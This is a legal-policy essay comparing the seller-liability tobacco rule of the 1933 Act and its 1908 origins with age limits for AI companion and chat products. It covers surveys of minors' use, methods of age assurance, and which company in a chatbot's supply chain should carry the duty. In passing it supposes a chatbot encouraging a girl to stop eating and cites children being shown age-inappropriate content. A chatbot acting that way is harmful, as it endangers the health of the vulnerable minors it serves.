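# Making Sellers Answer for Age Limits: The 1933 Tobacco Rule and AI Companion and Chat Products

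## What the 1933 Act requires and which AI products are compared with it

The Children and Young Persons Act 1933 is a UK statute that consolidated the child protection law of England and Wales, including rules on cruelty, employment and the treatment of children in court. Section 7 makes it an offence to sell tobacco to a child, but the child who buys it commits no offence. Shopkeepers therefore have to judge whether a customer is old enough, and they pay the fine if they get it wrong.

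AI chatbots are programs that reply to typed or spoken messages in ordinary language. The most popular ones set a minimum age of 13, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), but many younger children use them. If a legislature wants an age limit to hold, it has to make someone responsible for it. One option, used in tobacco law for more than a century, is to hold the seller responsible. A seller here means the person or firm that supplies an age-restricted product to its user, whether or not the user pays, since many chat products are free. The difficulty is that a firm supplying a chatbot cannot see who is typing.

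### The tobacco offence from 1908 to 2027

Section 7(1) of the *Children and Young Persons Act, 1933*, as originally enacted, applied to anyone who sold tobacco or cigarette papers to a person "apparently under the age of sixteen years". Magistrates could fine the seller up to £2 for a first offence, £5 for a second and £10 for any later one, regardless of the quantity sold.

The ban covered sales to a child "whether for his own use or not", so a shop had to turn away a boy whose father had sent him out for cigarettes. Selling a child other tobacco, such as pipe tobacco, was not an offence if the seller did not know, and had no reason to believe, that the child meant to use it. The section also exempted buyers who worked in the tobacco trade and boy messengers in uniform. Its other provisions let a court order precautions at vending machines and required constables to seize tobacco from children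 smoking in the street.

Little of this was new in 1933, because the Children Act 1908 already punished the sale of cigarettes to anyone apparently under sixteen, with the same three fines. The *Protection of Children (Tobacco) Act 1986* repealed the exception for pipe tobacco and extended the law to products for oral or nasal use. The *Children and Young Persons (Protection from Tobacco) Act 1991* removed the word "apparently", so the offence depends on the buyer's actual age. It also replaced the three fines with a single maximum of £2,500, which is level 4 on the standard scale of fines for minor offences. The same Act gave sellers a due diligence defence, under which a seller is not convicted if he proves that he took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid the offence. Those amendments took effect on 1 March 1992. *The Children and Young Persons (Sale of Tobacco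 etc.) Order 2007* raised the age limit from sixteen to eighteen for sales on or after 1 October 2007.

Schedule 7 of the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* will repeal section 7 of the 1933 Act on 1 January 2027. Schedule 6, in force since 29 October 2026, repealed several neighbouring provisions of the 1933 Act but left section 7 in place. Section 44 of the new Act refers to both schedules. The new Act takes effect in stages, starting on 29 April 2026, according to *The Tobacco and Vapes Act* by the health charity Action on Smoking and Health (ASH).

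In December 2026, section 7 is still in force in England and Wales for a few more weeks. As amended, it makes it an offence to sell tobacco or cigarette papers to a person under eighteen. The fine is up to level 4, and sellers can use the due diligence defence. Since 29 October, local authorities have also been able to offer a seller a fixed penalty instead of prosecution. In Wales the penalty is £200, or £100 if the seller pays within 14 days.

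From 1 January 2027, section 1 of the 2026 Act makes it an offence to sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. On that first day the offence covers sales to everyone under eighteen and to anyone turning eighteen that day. The effective age limit then rises by a year every year. A seller has a defence if he took the steps specified in regulations to verify the customer's date of birth, or otherwise took all reasonable steps to avoid the offence. For vapes and nicotine products, Parliament kept a fixed limit of eighteen, with a defence in the same form. The repeal of section 7 therefore changes who may buy tobacco but leaves the duty on the seller, where Parliament put it in 1908. A chatbot rule on this pattern would borrow from law that is still changing, and the 2026 wording is probably a better template than the 1933 wording.

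### AI companions, general chatbots and the firms behind them

An AI companion is a chatbot designed to sustain a personal or emotional relationship with its user. It typically has a name and a character, and the user returns to it as they would to a friend. *Talking to machines*, which Herbert, Lister and colleagues (2026) wrote for eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, distinguishes companions from AI assistants, which are general chatbots that their makers present as tools for finding information, doing tasks and learning. eSafety's *From homework to heartache* gives Character.AI and Anima AI as examples of companions, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of assistants.

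eSafety describes the boundary between companions and mainstream assistants as increasingly blurred, with both now offering "memory, personalisation and human-like interaction". Its researchers also found many children using mainstream assistants much as others use companions, to talk over personal issues and look for reassurance. A definition based on what the product was built for will miss those conversations, but one based on how people use it will cover nearly every chatbot on the market.

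Several firms may be involved in providing an AI product to a child. A developer trains the AI model, the system that produces the replies. A deployer offers users a product built on that model, adding a name, an interface, instructions for how the model should behave and often a memory of past conversations. One company can do both, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, while a small company with a companion product may rent a model from a developer. An app store, such as Apple's or Google's, lists the product, delivers it to the phone and often takes the payment. Users may instead open the same product in a web browser.

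Some chatbots are built into products that children already have. Michael Robb, presenting research by the US nonprofit Common Sense Media, listed Meta's companions, which the company builds into Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook. A regulator can identify the companies responsible for at least the dedicated apps. In October 2025, eSafety sent formal notices to the companies behind four companions. Its *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* names the companies as Chai Research Corp., Character Technologies, Chub AI Inc. and Glimpse.AI, the maker of Nomi.

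### How many minors use them

Surveys of general chatbot use roughly agree. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, reported on a nationally representative survey of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. It found that 36% of nine-year-olds, 55% of eleven-year-olds and 73% of thirteen-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion. Nearly half of teenagers (47%) used AI at least weekly in their free time. An earlier survey of 1,204 children, Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), put chatbot use in March at 67% across the same ages and 58% among those aged 9 to 12. The 58% figure is higher than the "nearly half" in the October survey, probably because the October questions covered only free time and so left out use at school.

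Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) found that 64% of Americans aged 13 to 17 use chatbots and that about three in ten of the whole age group use them every day. In Australia, eSafety surveyed 1,950 children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026 and found that 78% had used an AI assistant. The share was lower in the UK, where *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, found that 56% of those aged 8 to 17 use AI of any kind.

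Estimates of companion use vary more widely. The most quoted figure, 72% of American teenagers, comes from Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025). eSafety's figure for Australian children is 8%, which the regulator estimates is about 200,000 children. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that such numbers may reflect different definitions and may not measure the same thing. Comparing the survey questions supports this. Two of the rows below come from press reports. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* broke Pew's results down by product, and NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covered a survey of 5,500 students by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity.

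| What the survey counted | Who answered | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ever used an AI companion, as distinct from an assistant | Australia, 10–17, early 2026 | 8% | eSafety |
| Used Character.AI | US, 13–17, late 2025 | 9% | Engadget |
| Used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend" | UK, 8–17, published May 2026 | 11% | Ofcom |
| Discussed feelings or personal problems with AI | US, AI users aged 9–17, March 2026 | 37% | Common Sense Media |
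| Use a chatbot both for schoolwork and for company or in distress | US students, 9–17, published October 2026 | Nearly two-thirds | NPR |
| Used "AI companions", with Meta AI among the examples | US, 13–17, April–May 2025 | 72% | Common Sense Media |

The first two rows come from different countries and different questions but give almost the same figure: about one minor in twelve has used a product sold as a companion. The 37% is a share of AI users only, and is roughly 32% of all the children in that survey. That is close to another result in Robb's presentation, that 33% of American teenagers use AI companions for social interaction and relationships. So a law confined to dedicated companions would cover a small market and miss most of the conversations that worry its sponsors, which would happen on general chatbots.

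The harm those conversations do is less certain than the harm of tobacco. The JED Foundation found that students who turn to AI in distress are more likely to report poor mental health, but its head of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data cannot establish whether AI use contributes to the distress or distressed students seek out AI. In the March survey by Common Sense Media, 17% of young chatbot users recalled a chatbot showing or telling them something that felt wrong for their age. That is a reason to take an age limit seriously, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be or whether refusing the child altogether is the right response.

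### Three kinds of age assurance

Age assurance means any method of establishing how old a user is, or whether the user is above an age limit. The methods fall into three kinds according to the evidence they use.

Age verification relies on a document or a trusted record, as when a shop assistant asks for a passport or a website asks for a photograph of one. The *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* describes the offline version in a provision, not yet in force, about handing over tobacco in Wales. Under that provision, the accused is treated as having taken reasonable steps if he asked for evidence of age and the evidence would have convinced a reasonable person.

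Age estimation judges a user's age from a physical feature, usually the face. The user looks into a phone camera, and software estimates their age without needing a name. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that Ofcom found facial age estimation had become the most common method of checking age by January 2026, and that 51% of British children aged 8 to 17 on popular services had been asked to prove their age.

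Age inference means estimating a user's age from their behaviour. A chatbot provider might treat an account as a minor's because the messages are about Year 9 homework and stop during school hours. The user does not have to show anything and may not know that a check is happening.

Asking users to type in a date of birth belongs to none of the three, because it doesn't verify the answer. eSafety found that the four companion services it questioned relied mainly on self-declared age at sign-up, and said that in Australia this is "no longer good enough".

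### Five features of a shop sale

Parliament could keep Section 7 short because it did not need to spell out five features of a tobacco sale in 1933: an identifiable seller, a visible buyer, a single transaction, an age check that left no record and a product that was the same for every buyer. All five are in doubt for a chatbot, some more seriously than others.

The tobacco seller was the person who took the money and handed over the packet, and a constable could go into the shop and ask for their name. A child's conversation with a chat product depends on the developer, the deployer and the app store, which may be in three different countries.

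Under the 1933 Act, the buyer stood at the counter, and the seller only had to look to judge whether they were "apparently under the age of sixteen". Even the exemption for messenger boys depended on a visible sign, their uniform. A chatbot provider cannot see its users and sometimes does not even have their names. Common Sense Media points out that people can use ChatGPT without signing up.

The seller's offence under section 7 was tied to a sale that took a minute. A constable might later seize the cigarettes from a child smoking in the street, but the seller had no further duty under that section. A conversation with a chatbot runs for weeks or months, and the provider supplies the product afresh with every reply. The provider therefore has far more occasions to break the rule than a tobacconist had, but it also learns more about the user over time, as when someone who first passed for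 an adult later mentions a school exam.

A shopkeeper who judged a customer's age by sight created no record that could later be stolen or misused, and most adult customers never noticed the check. An online check of a face or a passport creates data, at least briefly, and somebody has to decide whether to keep it. The user would like the data deleted, but the provider may need it to prove to a court that it checked.

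Lastly, a tobacconist could only sell a packet of cigarettes or refuse to, because the packet was the same for every buyer. A chatbot composes each reply for the individual user, and the deployer can change what it will discuss, how intimate it becomes and what it remembers. A provider that believes a user is fourteen can therefore refuse service, as the tobacconist had to, or supply a different product.

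## Deciding whether the duty falls on the seller, the minor or the parent

A company that supplies a chatbot to a fourteen-year-old can argue that the child, who typed in a false date of birth, or the parent, who paid for the phone, might have prevented it. Parliament faced the same choice between seller, child and parent in 1908, when it wrote the tobacco rule that the 1933 Act later re-enacted. The government's first approach was to punish both the child and the shopkeeper.

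### The child's offence and why the government dropped it

Herbert Samuel, the junior Home Office minister in charge of the Children Bill, introduced it on 10 February 1908. According to Hansard (1908), the official record of parliamentary debates, he proposed to ban the sale of cigarettes to anyone under sixteen and to ban under-sixteens from smoking in streets and public places. A child caught smoking in public would get a reprimand the first time and "a light fine" after that. In October Arnold Lupton, who opposed the clauses, gave the child's fines as 5 shillings for a second offence and 10 for a third (Hansard, 1908). The shopkeeper's fines started at £2 (40 shillings).

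The child's offence, Clause 41 of the Bill, had passed its committee by only two votes, even though Samuel had promised to soften it. The committee had approved the ban on sales, Clause 39, by two to one. Under the softened version of Clause 41, a first offence would lead only to a notice to the parent. A juvenile court could reprimand the child for a second offence and impose a fine of up to 5 shillings for a third.

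On 12 October Lord Robert Cecil, a Conservative, asked the House of Commons to send all the tobacco clauses to a select committee for more evidence. He lost by 44 votes to 164, but Samuel gave up Clause 41 the next day.

Samuel's reasons, as reported in Hansard, were mostly practical. The Bill had 135 clauses and could not get through a crowded session without the Opposition's goodwill. Arthur Balfour, the Leader of the Opposition, told ministers more bluntly that his party could still stop the Bill if it wanted to. Samuel added that his own promises had made Clause 41 cumbersome, and that he had never thought it one of the important clauses and cared far more about the ban on sales. He also thought it wise to go slowly on a subject new to English law and to keep public opinion on his side. He would still have liked to keep the offence for "the little boy who was defiant". The House deleted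 it without a vote.

The rule that only the seller is liable began partly as a concession to get a long Bill passed. Samuel acknowledged that many people disliked using the criminal law on children who smoked, but he did not say he shared their objection. Anyone who copies the 1933 rule into a chatbot law can't assume that Parliament derived it from first principles, and will need reasons that hold up today.

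Some of the Bill's supporters thought the result unfair. One said it was hardly right to penalise only the seller while the law still let children smoke. Another member, who had put down an amendment to have the child whipped, complained that "the one person they desired to get at was not got at".

### Bravado, parents and the shopkeeper's complaint

Cecil's main argument on 12 October was that making smoking an offence would make it more attractive to boys. He thought they got little pleasure from cigarettes at five a penny and smoked "in order to swagger" and look older than they were. The following day Sir Frederick Banbury, the member for the City of London, said he had smoked at school in Winchester because he knew he would be flogged if caught. Balfour imagined a boy stepping through a gate into a field, where the law did not apply, and puffing smoke in a policeman's face.

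This argument applies poorly to chatbots, because bravado needs an audience. Boys smoked in the street to be seen, but a teenager who talks to an AI companion at night about a quarrel with a friend usually doesn't want anyone to know. Making it an offence for minors to use the product might add some glamour, but secrecy seems the bigger danger. A girl whom a chatbot has encouraged to stop eating would have to admit to an offence to tell a teacher about it. She would also be the best witness against the company, and few such witnesses will come forward if they can be prosecuted.

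Banbury objected that bringing up children was the parents' responsibility and that each new law relieved them of a little more of it. "What was the use of having a parent at all?" he asked. Another speaker, whom Hansard does not identify, also held parents responsible but wanted Parliament to drop the tobacco clauses and prosecute the parents of children who smoked.

Samuel replied that parental discipline was better than the state's, but asked what should happen where there was none. The Home Secretary, Herbert Gladstone, gave a better answer, that boys never smoked in front of their parents and the law put no limit on the tobacco they could buy. Stopping shops from selling to them, he said, would help parents do something they could not do alone. One opponent found it "very remarkable" that a boy could smoke habitually without his parents noticing.

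On that last point, Gladstone's case is stronger for a chatbot than for a cigarette. A chatbot leaves no smell, and a child can use it in bed on the same phone they use for homework. Parents do have one advantage with chatbots, because many products keep a conversation history that a parent with the password can read. But reading it is a serious intrusion, and it shows the parent only what has already happened.

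The government wanted to work with parents, but it would not require the police to notify them. The notice to parents had disappeared along with Clause 41, and Walter Guinness, another Conservative, tried to restore it with an amendment requiring the police to write to the parent of every child from whom they took cigarettes. The committee had rejected the idea by a single vote. Samuel opposed it because the police would have to trace every child's name and address, and he preferred to let each force decide. The House rejected the amendment by 207 to 55. One critic called the refusal a "sinister comment" on the government's claim that it wanted the parents' help.

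Bowles, the member for Norwood, defended the shopkeeper, who would also have the awkward job of judging ages by eye. He argued that if smoking was wrong, the parent was most responsible and the boy next, yet the parent got off and the small retailer would carry the burden. His ranking of blame may well have been right, but the case for putting the legal duty on the seller depends on rejecting blame as the basis for assigning it.

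### Taking the cigarette without punishing the child

The Act also dealt with the child directly. Clause 40 required constables and uniformed park-keepers to seize cigarettes from anyone apparently under sixteen whom they found smoking in a street or public place. In February Samuel had predicted that seizure would work better than fines. In October he defended it as a substitute for prosecution that would make clear to the child that the law treated smoking as bad for him.

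Opponents mocked this clause. Samuel had promised not to let constables search anyone, so a boy could put the packet in his pocket and surrender only the cigarette he was smoking. Cecil described a boy leading a policeman on a long chase, giving up a quarter of an inch of cigarette and then lighting another. Another member pictured a stout, elderly park-keeper surrounded by boys just out of reach. The House kept the clause by 181 votes to 61, and Samuel admitted that the ban on searches weakened it.

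The duty to seize cigarettes from children passed into section 7 of the 1933 Act and will end when that section is repealed. For more than a century, the seller has committed an offence and the child has not, though the child could still have the cigarettes seized.

When a chatbot provider learns that a user is under age, it can do something similar without a constable by closing the account or switching the user to a restricted version. The child may lose more than the fifth of a penny that a boy lost when a policeman took his cigarette in 1908. Closing a companion account may take away months of conversation with something the child treats as a friend, so a provider should plan how it ends the service as well as when.

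### Scotland's offence of buying tobacco

Scotland tried the arrangement that the Commons had turned down. The Tobacco and Primary Medical Services (Scotland) Act 2010 made it an offence for anyone under eighteen to buy tobacco and allowed the police to confiscate tobacco from under-eighteens. Section 54 of the *Tobacco and Vapes Act 2026* repeals the purchase offence and section 55 repeals the power to confiscate, with section 175 governing when both repeals take effect. The part of the Act containing these repeals also adds to sellers' duties by extending Scotland's register of tobacco retailers and introducing new provisions on age verification.

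The new UK-wide age limit rises every year, which would in any case have made the purchase offence look odd. If the offence had covered only under-eighteens, a seventeen-year-old who bought cigarettes in 2030 would have broken the law but a twenty-year-old would not, even though the shop could not lawfully sell to either.

Making it an offence for minors to buy a product also complicates enforcement, because officers check shops by sending in a teenager to try to buy it. The teenager commits the offence unless the statute makes an exception for the test. A chatbot law that penalised minors would need the same exception for researchers' and regulators' test accounts, including those used by volunteers under eighteen.

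### What American penalties on minors achieved

Cecil predicted that punishment would encourage smoking, but the Commons had no evidence to test this against. Some evidence later came from the United States, where most states passed laws that penalise minors for buying, using or possessing tobacco, usually with a fine, a class about smoking or community service. These laws did not replace the ban on sales.

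In *Teen Penalties for Tobacco Possession, Use, and Purchase* (2003), Melanie Wakefield and Gary Giovino reviewed the arguments and research and concluded that such penalties were unlikely to reduce teenage smoking much, largely because teenage smokers had little chance of being caught. They also worried that the penalties could undermine parents' discipline, a concern similar to Banbury's, and take attention away from the companies that marketed the cigarettes.

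A randomised trial gave the penalties more support. In *A Randomized Trial Evaluating Tobacco Possession-Use-Purchase Laws in the USA* (2008), Jason, Pokorny and Adams randomly assigned 24 Illinois towns to two groups. Both groups worked to stop shops selling to minors, and in one group the police also enforced the law against minors who had tobacco. Over the following years, tobacco use among pupils rose more slowly in that group than in the towns that acted only against shops.

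That result counts against the strong form of the bravado argument, because penalties did not increase smoking. But every town in the trial was already acting against its shops, so the trial measured the extra effect of penalising minors as well. It does not show that a legislature can penalise minors instead of sellers.

Even the extra effect would be hard to reproduce with chatbots. An Illinois police officer could see a fourteen-year-old smoking outside a school, but a passer-by can't tell whether a fourteen-year-old with a phone is talking to an AI companion or messaging a friend. The authorities would need the provider's records to enforce a penalty on minors, and a provider that can identify under-age users well enough to report them can also refuse them service.

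### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi set out a general way to choose between possible duty-holders. He argued that the law should minimize the combined cost of accidents and the precautions people take to avoid them. A court or legislature often doesn't know which precautions are worth taking, so Calabresi proposed putting the cost of the harm on the party who can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to take exactly those precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent.

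Two years later, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (1972). They asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of avoiding it and to act on the comparison. The refinement matters for children, who may have the easiest access to the relevant information but still be badly placed to use it.

A fifteen-year-old who opens a companion app knows her own age and can easily state it truthfully. On the first version of the test, she looks like the person who could most easily prevent the harm, by a wide margin. But she wants the product, and any harm is likely to build up over months in ways she can't foresee on the first evening. She bears that harm with or without a law, and if the prospect of it doesn't deter her, a small fine she will probably never have to pay is unlikely to.

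Many chatbots depend on the minor to be honest about their age. If a service asks for a date of birth and accepts whatever the user types, it leaves enforcement of the age limit to the person who wants to get round it.

Her parent also knows her age, and knows much more about her, such as whether she is lonely, easily led or has been ill. The parent may also control the phone, but can't change the product or keep up with the market. If the parent blocks one companion app, there are others, and several work in a web browser. Each family has to repeat this work, and children whose parents have the least time or technical skill don't need less protection than other children.

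The provider starts out knowing less about the girl than she or her parent does, but it can act once for everybody. It can build an age check, change what the chatbot will say to a user who may be a minor, and search its records for signs that the check is failing. It can also compare the cost of these measures with the revenue, the comparison Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted somebody to make.

The provider's costs are not always the lowest, though, because it has to check every user to find the minors. Suppose that one age check costs *c*, including the nuisance to the user, and that a fraction *p* of users are minors. If the check catches every minor, finding each one costs *c*/*p*. If a check costs £0.50 and a quarter of users are minors, that is £2 per minor. If only one user in a hundred is a minor, it is £50, nearly all of which falls on adults. A parent's effort, by contrast, is needed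 only in homes with a child. An hour of a parent's time could well be cheaper than checking every user of an accounting tool that children rarely touch, but it almost certainly isn't cheaper for a companion app that is popular in schools.

The duty is also much easier to enforce if it falls on the seller. In Australia, eSafety had four companies to question about AI companions, while an estimated 200,000 children use them. A regulator can investigate four companies, or even forty, but it could never investigate that many children or their parents, and the few it did pursue could reasonably ask why they were chosen.

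A provider will object that the tobacconist could at least see his customer. Members debating the 1908 Bill considered sellers who could not. One pointed out that newspapers advertised cigarettes by post in return for stamps. The Attorney-General for Ireland replied that the clause did not apply to postal sales and that a postal seller could not be convicted. Gladstone was not troubled by this gap, because the boys who smoked most did not get their cigarettes by post.

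The Bill had a different rule for vending machines, where no seller saw the buyer either. The owner committed no offence when a child used one. If a court found that children were using a machine extensively, it could order the owner to take precautions. Samuel suggested posting an attendant or moving the machine. An owner who ignored the order faced a fine of up to £5, plus up to £1 for each day he continued to ignore it.

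The provider of a popular chatbot is in the same position as the owner of a vending machine. It has chosen to supply the product without staff who see the customer, and it can find out who its users are. Gladstone excused postal sellers because few boys bought tobacco by post. That reason doesn't apply to chatbots, which most of the thirteen-year-olds in the Youth AI Safety Institute's American survey had used. The vending-machine clause also shows that a legislature can put the duty on a seller who cannot see the buyer without making that seller guilty of every sale to a child.

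In 2025, New York and California both passed laws on AI companions that place duties on the company operating the product. Neither law punishes a minor for using a companion or a parent for allowing it. Australia took the same approach to its minimum age of sixteen for social media, which has applied since December 2025. Platforms can be fined, but children and parents cannot. Legislators may have found it easier to make demands of technology companies than of voters with children, but the cheapest-preventer test supports their choice for products that many minors use.

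### What the law can leave to parents

Parents still matter. The best case for parental control is that children of the same age differ, but a statute sets the same limit for all of them. A parent might reasonably let a shy fifteen-year-old practise conversation with a chatbot, or keep a confident seventeen-year-old away from one after a bad experience. Any single age limit gets at least one of those cases wrong.

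The 1908 ban openly overrode parents, since a father could not send his son to buy cigarettes for him. Banbury called this class legislation because a richer man could send a servant. Jesse Collings, who as the youngest of a large family had fetched the beer and tobacco every day, said that working households had nobody else to send. Samuel gave way on pipe tobacco, which a boy could still buy for his father, but not on cigarettes. He told the House that the father "must buy them himself", because if a shop could sell to any boy who said they were for someone else, every boy would say so and the ban would be useless.

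The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that lets a minor in with a parent's permission. If the minor only has to tick a box marked "my parent agrees", the claim is as unverified as the boy's story about his father. Permission can only work if the provider has good grounds to think that it came from an adult responsible for the child, which means checking the adult as well. That makes the exception harder to administer, and a legislature might decide, as Samuel did, that it isn't worth having for the riskiest products.

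Parents can also restrict their children's access, and for this they need much less from the provider. Samuel gave an example while defending the rule on pipe tobacco, which depended on what the shopkeeper had reason to believe. He said a worried father might go round the local tobacconists and tell them not to serve his son. After that, none of those shopkeepers could claim ignorance.

A chatbot law could give parents the same power. A parent who tells a provider that an account belongs to a twelve-year-old has supplied, with little effort, the fact that the provider found hardest to discover. The law could require the provider to act on such a notice unless it has good evidence that the notice is false. It would need some protection against misuse, since a controlling partner or a malicious classmate could also send a notice. An adult wrongly reported as a child should be able to prove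 their age and keep using the account. Parents would not be liable for failing to send a notice, and the provider couldn't use their silence as a defence.

The duty is harder to assign when an adult helps a minor past the check. The 1908 Bill originally covered people who bought cigarettes for a child, a provision aimed particularly at older boys. Samuel dropped those words too, because he expected them to cause a long argument. One member promptly predicted that boys of seventeen would buy for younger friends and take a cigarette as commission. Parliament did not make buying for a minor an offence in England and Wales until the Children and Families Act 2014. The new Act keeps the rule. From 1 January 2027, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco* (2024), anyone aged eighteen or over who buys tobacco for a person born on or after 1 January 2009 will commit an offence. That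 description includes no exemption for parents, so a mother who buys cigarettes for her seventeen-year-old will be as liable as a stranger.

An adult could get a minor past a chatbot's age check by showing his own face to the camera or handing over a phone that was already logged in. A proxy offence modelled on the tobacco one would rightly cover a man who sells verified accounts to schoolchildren. It would also cover a father who lets his daughter use his account to ask a general chatbot about photosynthesis, which a regulator could discover only by looking into his home. A drafter who wants a proxy offence would do better to limit it to people who supply access for money or who supply it to children outside their own family.

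## Identifying the seller of an AI chat product

Section 7 of the 1933 Act applies to "any person who sells" tobacco to someone under age. In a shop, those words can cover both the business that owns the cigarettes and the assistant who hands them over. In *Hotchin v Hindmarsh* (1891), an English court had already upheld the conviction of an employee who sold adulterated milk belonging to his employer. With a chatbot, software composes the replies and several companies help to deliver them, with no shop assistant involved. If a statute borrowed the 1933 wording, a court would have to work out which company was the seller.

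### What cigarette machines settled

The High Court considered sales made without a shop assistant in *London Borough of Merton, R (on the application of) v Sinclair Collis* (2010). Merton had sent children to buy cigarettes from machines in eight pubs, and it prosecuted the machines' owner, Sinclair Collis, a subsidiary of Imperial Tobacco. A district judge held that the owner could be fined only for ignoring a court order to take precautions. The 1908 debates had seemed to support that reading, but the High Court rejected it.

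On appeal, Mr Justice Mitting held that the ordinary offence also applied. He reasoned that a "person" who sells can be a company, because otherwise every tobacconist who wanted to sell to children would have formed one. A sale doesn't require the buyer and seller to meet. Sinclair Collis was the seller because it owned the cigarettes and offered them at a price, even though the machines stood in other people's pubs. The company argued that Parliament could not have meant to punish a seller who had no chance to judge the buyer's age. Mitting adopted the council's "hard answer" that a company selling by machine has deprived itself of that chance.

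Section 7 also let magistrates order either the machine's owner or the person on whose premises it stood to take precautions. Even if the owner had committed the offence, a court could require the publican, who controlled access to the machine, to help prevent another. This division of responsibility is a useful model for a chatbot's supply chain.

The case is less helpful on what counts as a sale. Mitting took his definition from the Sale of Goods Act 1979, which requires a transfer of goods for money. A free chatbot meets neither requirement, and even a paid subscription transfers no goods. A chatbot law should therefore put the duty on whoever "supplies" the product or "makes it available".

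Sinclair Collis also wanted to argue that its machines carried a notice restricting them to adults, so a child who ignored the notice was taking the cigarettes rather than buying them. Mitting left that question open. Chatbot companies give a similar notice when their terms of service set a minimum age. If the argument succeeded for them, a company could escape the duty by adding one sentence to a document few users read, so a drafter should expressly rule the argument out.

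### What each company can see and block

Suppose a company with six employees makes a companion app called Wren. It rents the model from a large developer. A fourteen-year-old girl downloads Wren from an app store onto a phone that her mother set up with the girl's real date of birth.

| Company | What it can learn about her age | What it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model | Hints in her messages, which usually arrive without her name | Single replies, or Wren's entire access to the model |
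| Wren's maker, the deployer | The date of birth she types, her conversation history, her hours of use and any age signal it receives | Her account, or particular features of it |
| App store | The date of birth on her store account and any link to a parent's account | The download, and purchases through the store |
| Operating system provider | The date of birth her mother entered | The app on that phone, and websites if her mother turns on a filter |
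| Payment provider | The name on the card, which may be her mother's | Payments only |

The store and the operating system provider start with the best information about the girl's age, because her mother supplied it, but they don't normally see what Wren's character says to the girl. The payment provider may mistake her for an adult if the payment is made with her mother's credit card, because British banks issue credit cards only to adults. If Wren is free, there is no payment provider.

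The developer receives every word of the conversation, but all requests come through Wren's account, so it may be unable to tell which messages come from the same person. It can still train the model to be careful when a message suggests that a child wrote it. That would protect the users of every app built on the model, including apps whose makers do nothing.

Developers' published terms on minors vary. In 2025 OpenAI let people use ChatGPT from age 13, with a parent's permission until they were 18, while Anthropic restricted its own Claude app to adults. Anthropic let other companies offer products built on Claude to minors if they added safeguards such as age checks and content filters. Google let teenagers use its Gemini app but barred other companies from putting Gemini into any service that under-18s were likely to use. If teenagers were likely to use Wren, these terms would bar it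 from running on Gemini and allow it to run on Claude only with the safeguards.

Such terms are a contract between two companies, so the girl's mother can't enforce them. The developer can rewrite them whenever it likes, and it loses a customer if it applies them strictly. A statute could reasonably give the developer a narrower duty, to stop supplying a deployer once a regulator has told it that the deployer is ignoring the age limit.

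The other companies' rules are mostly about accounts and ratings. Apple and Google involve a parent in setting up a young child's account. Since 2025 Apple's store has had ratings of 13+, 16+ and 18+, based on app makers' answers to a questionnaire. A parent can set the phone to block apps above a chosen rating. Her mother might well rely on that rating, but its accuracy depends on the answers Wren's maker gave.

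That leaves Wren's maker as the seller. It chose the character, offers it to the girl under its own name, and is the only one that can both follow her conversations over time and change the product for her. A workable definition of the seller would be the person who offers a chatbot to users and controls how it behaves towards them.

The 1933 Act made no exception for small tobacconists. Wren's maker will say that six people can't build an age-checking system, but a deployer can buy age checks from another company. Still, it is wasteful for every app on the phone to ask the girl's age when her mother has already given it once. Several American states now require the app store or the operating system to pass the mother's answer on to apps.

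### The Texas and Utah app-store laws

Texas and Utah treat the download as the moment of sale. Both states require an app store to verify a user's age and to get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys anything in it. The store must then tell the app's owner the user's age category. The statutes call the owner the "developer", which in Wren's case is the deployer. The company that trained the model has no duty under these statutes unless it has its own app.

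Texas passed its law in May 2025. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Texas App Store Accountability Act ENJOINED* notes that Apple and Google responded by building new tools for passing on age signals. The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but Judge Robert Pitman blocked it days earlier. According to JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025), he found that it probably violated the First Amendment by restricting speech based on its content.

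The injunction lasted about five months. An appeal court suspended it on 28 May 2026, and on 4 June the Fifth Circuit extended the suspension until the appeal ends (*Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito refused to intervene on 6 July (ABC News, *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law*, 2026). Texas can therefore enforce the law for now, although no appeal court has issued a final ruling that it is constitutional.

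The Fifth Circuit thought the law probably regulates commercial transactions, which receive less constitutional protection than other speech. It applied this to free apps too, because their users give "access to user data and private information" in return. That is a good argument for treating free chatbots like paid ones, but it doesn't make a free download a sale in English law. The court used it only to decide how strictly to review the statute. One of the three judges, Catharina Haynes, joined the decision to suspend the injunction but not the reasoning.

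Utah passed its law first, and Meta, X and Snap welcomed it in 2025. They had an interest in supporting it because it makes Apple and Google responsible for checking ages. The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) postponed the main duties to 6 May 2027. A minor's store account must be linked to a parent's, and an app's maker may ask the store to block minors from downloading the app. If Wren is meant for adults, its maker can use that power to stop the girl from downloading it.

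The amendments also took enforcement away from Utah's attorney general. A trade association then dropped its constitutional challenge, and McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* points out that companies may have to wait for a private lawsuit before they can bring another challenge. A harmed minor or parent can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but only for certain breaches, such as enforcing terms of service against a minor without parental consent or misusing age data. Failing to check a user's age is not one of them, so on the face of the text, nobody can sue under the Act for breach of its central duty.

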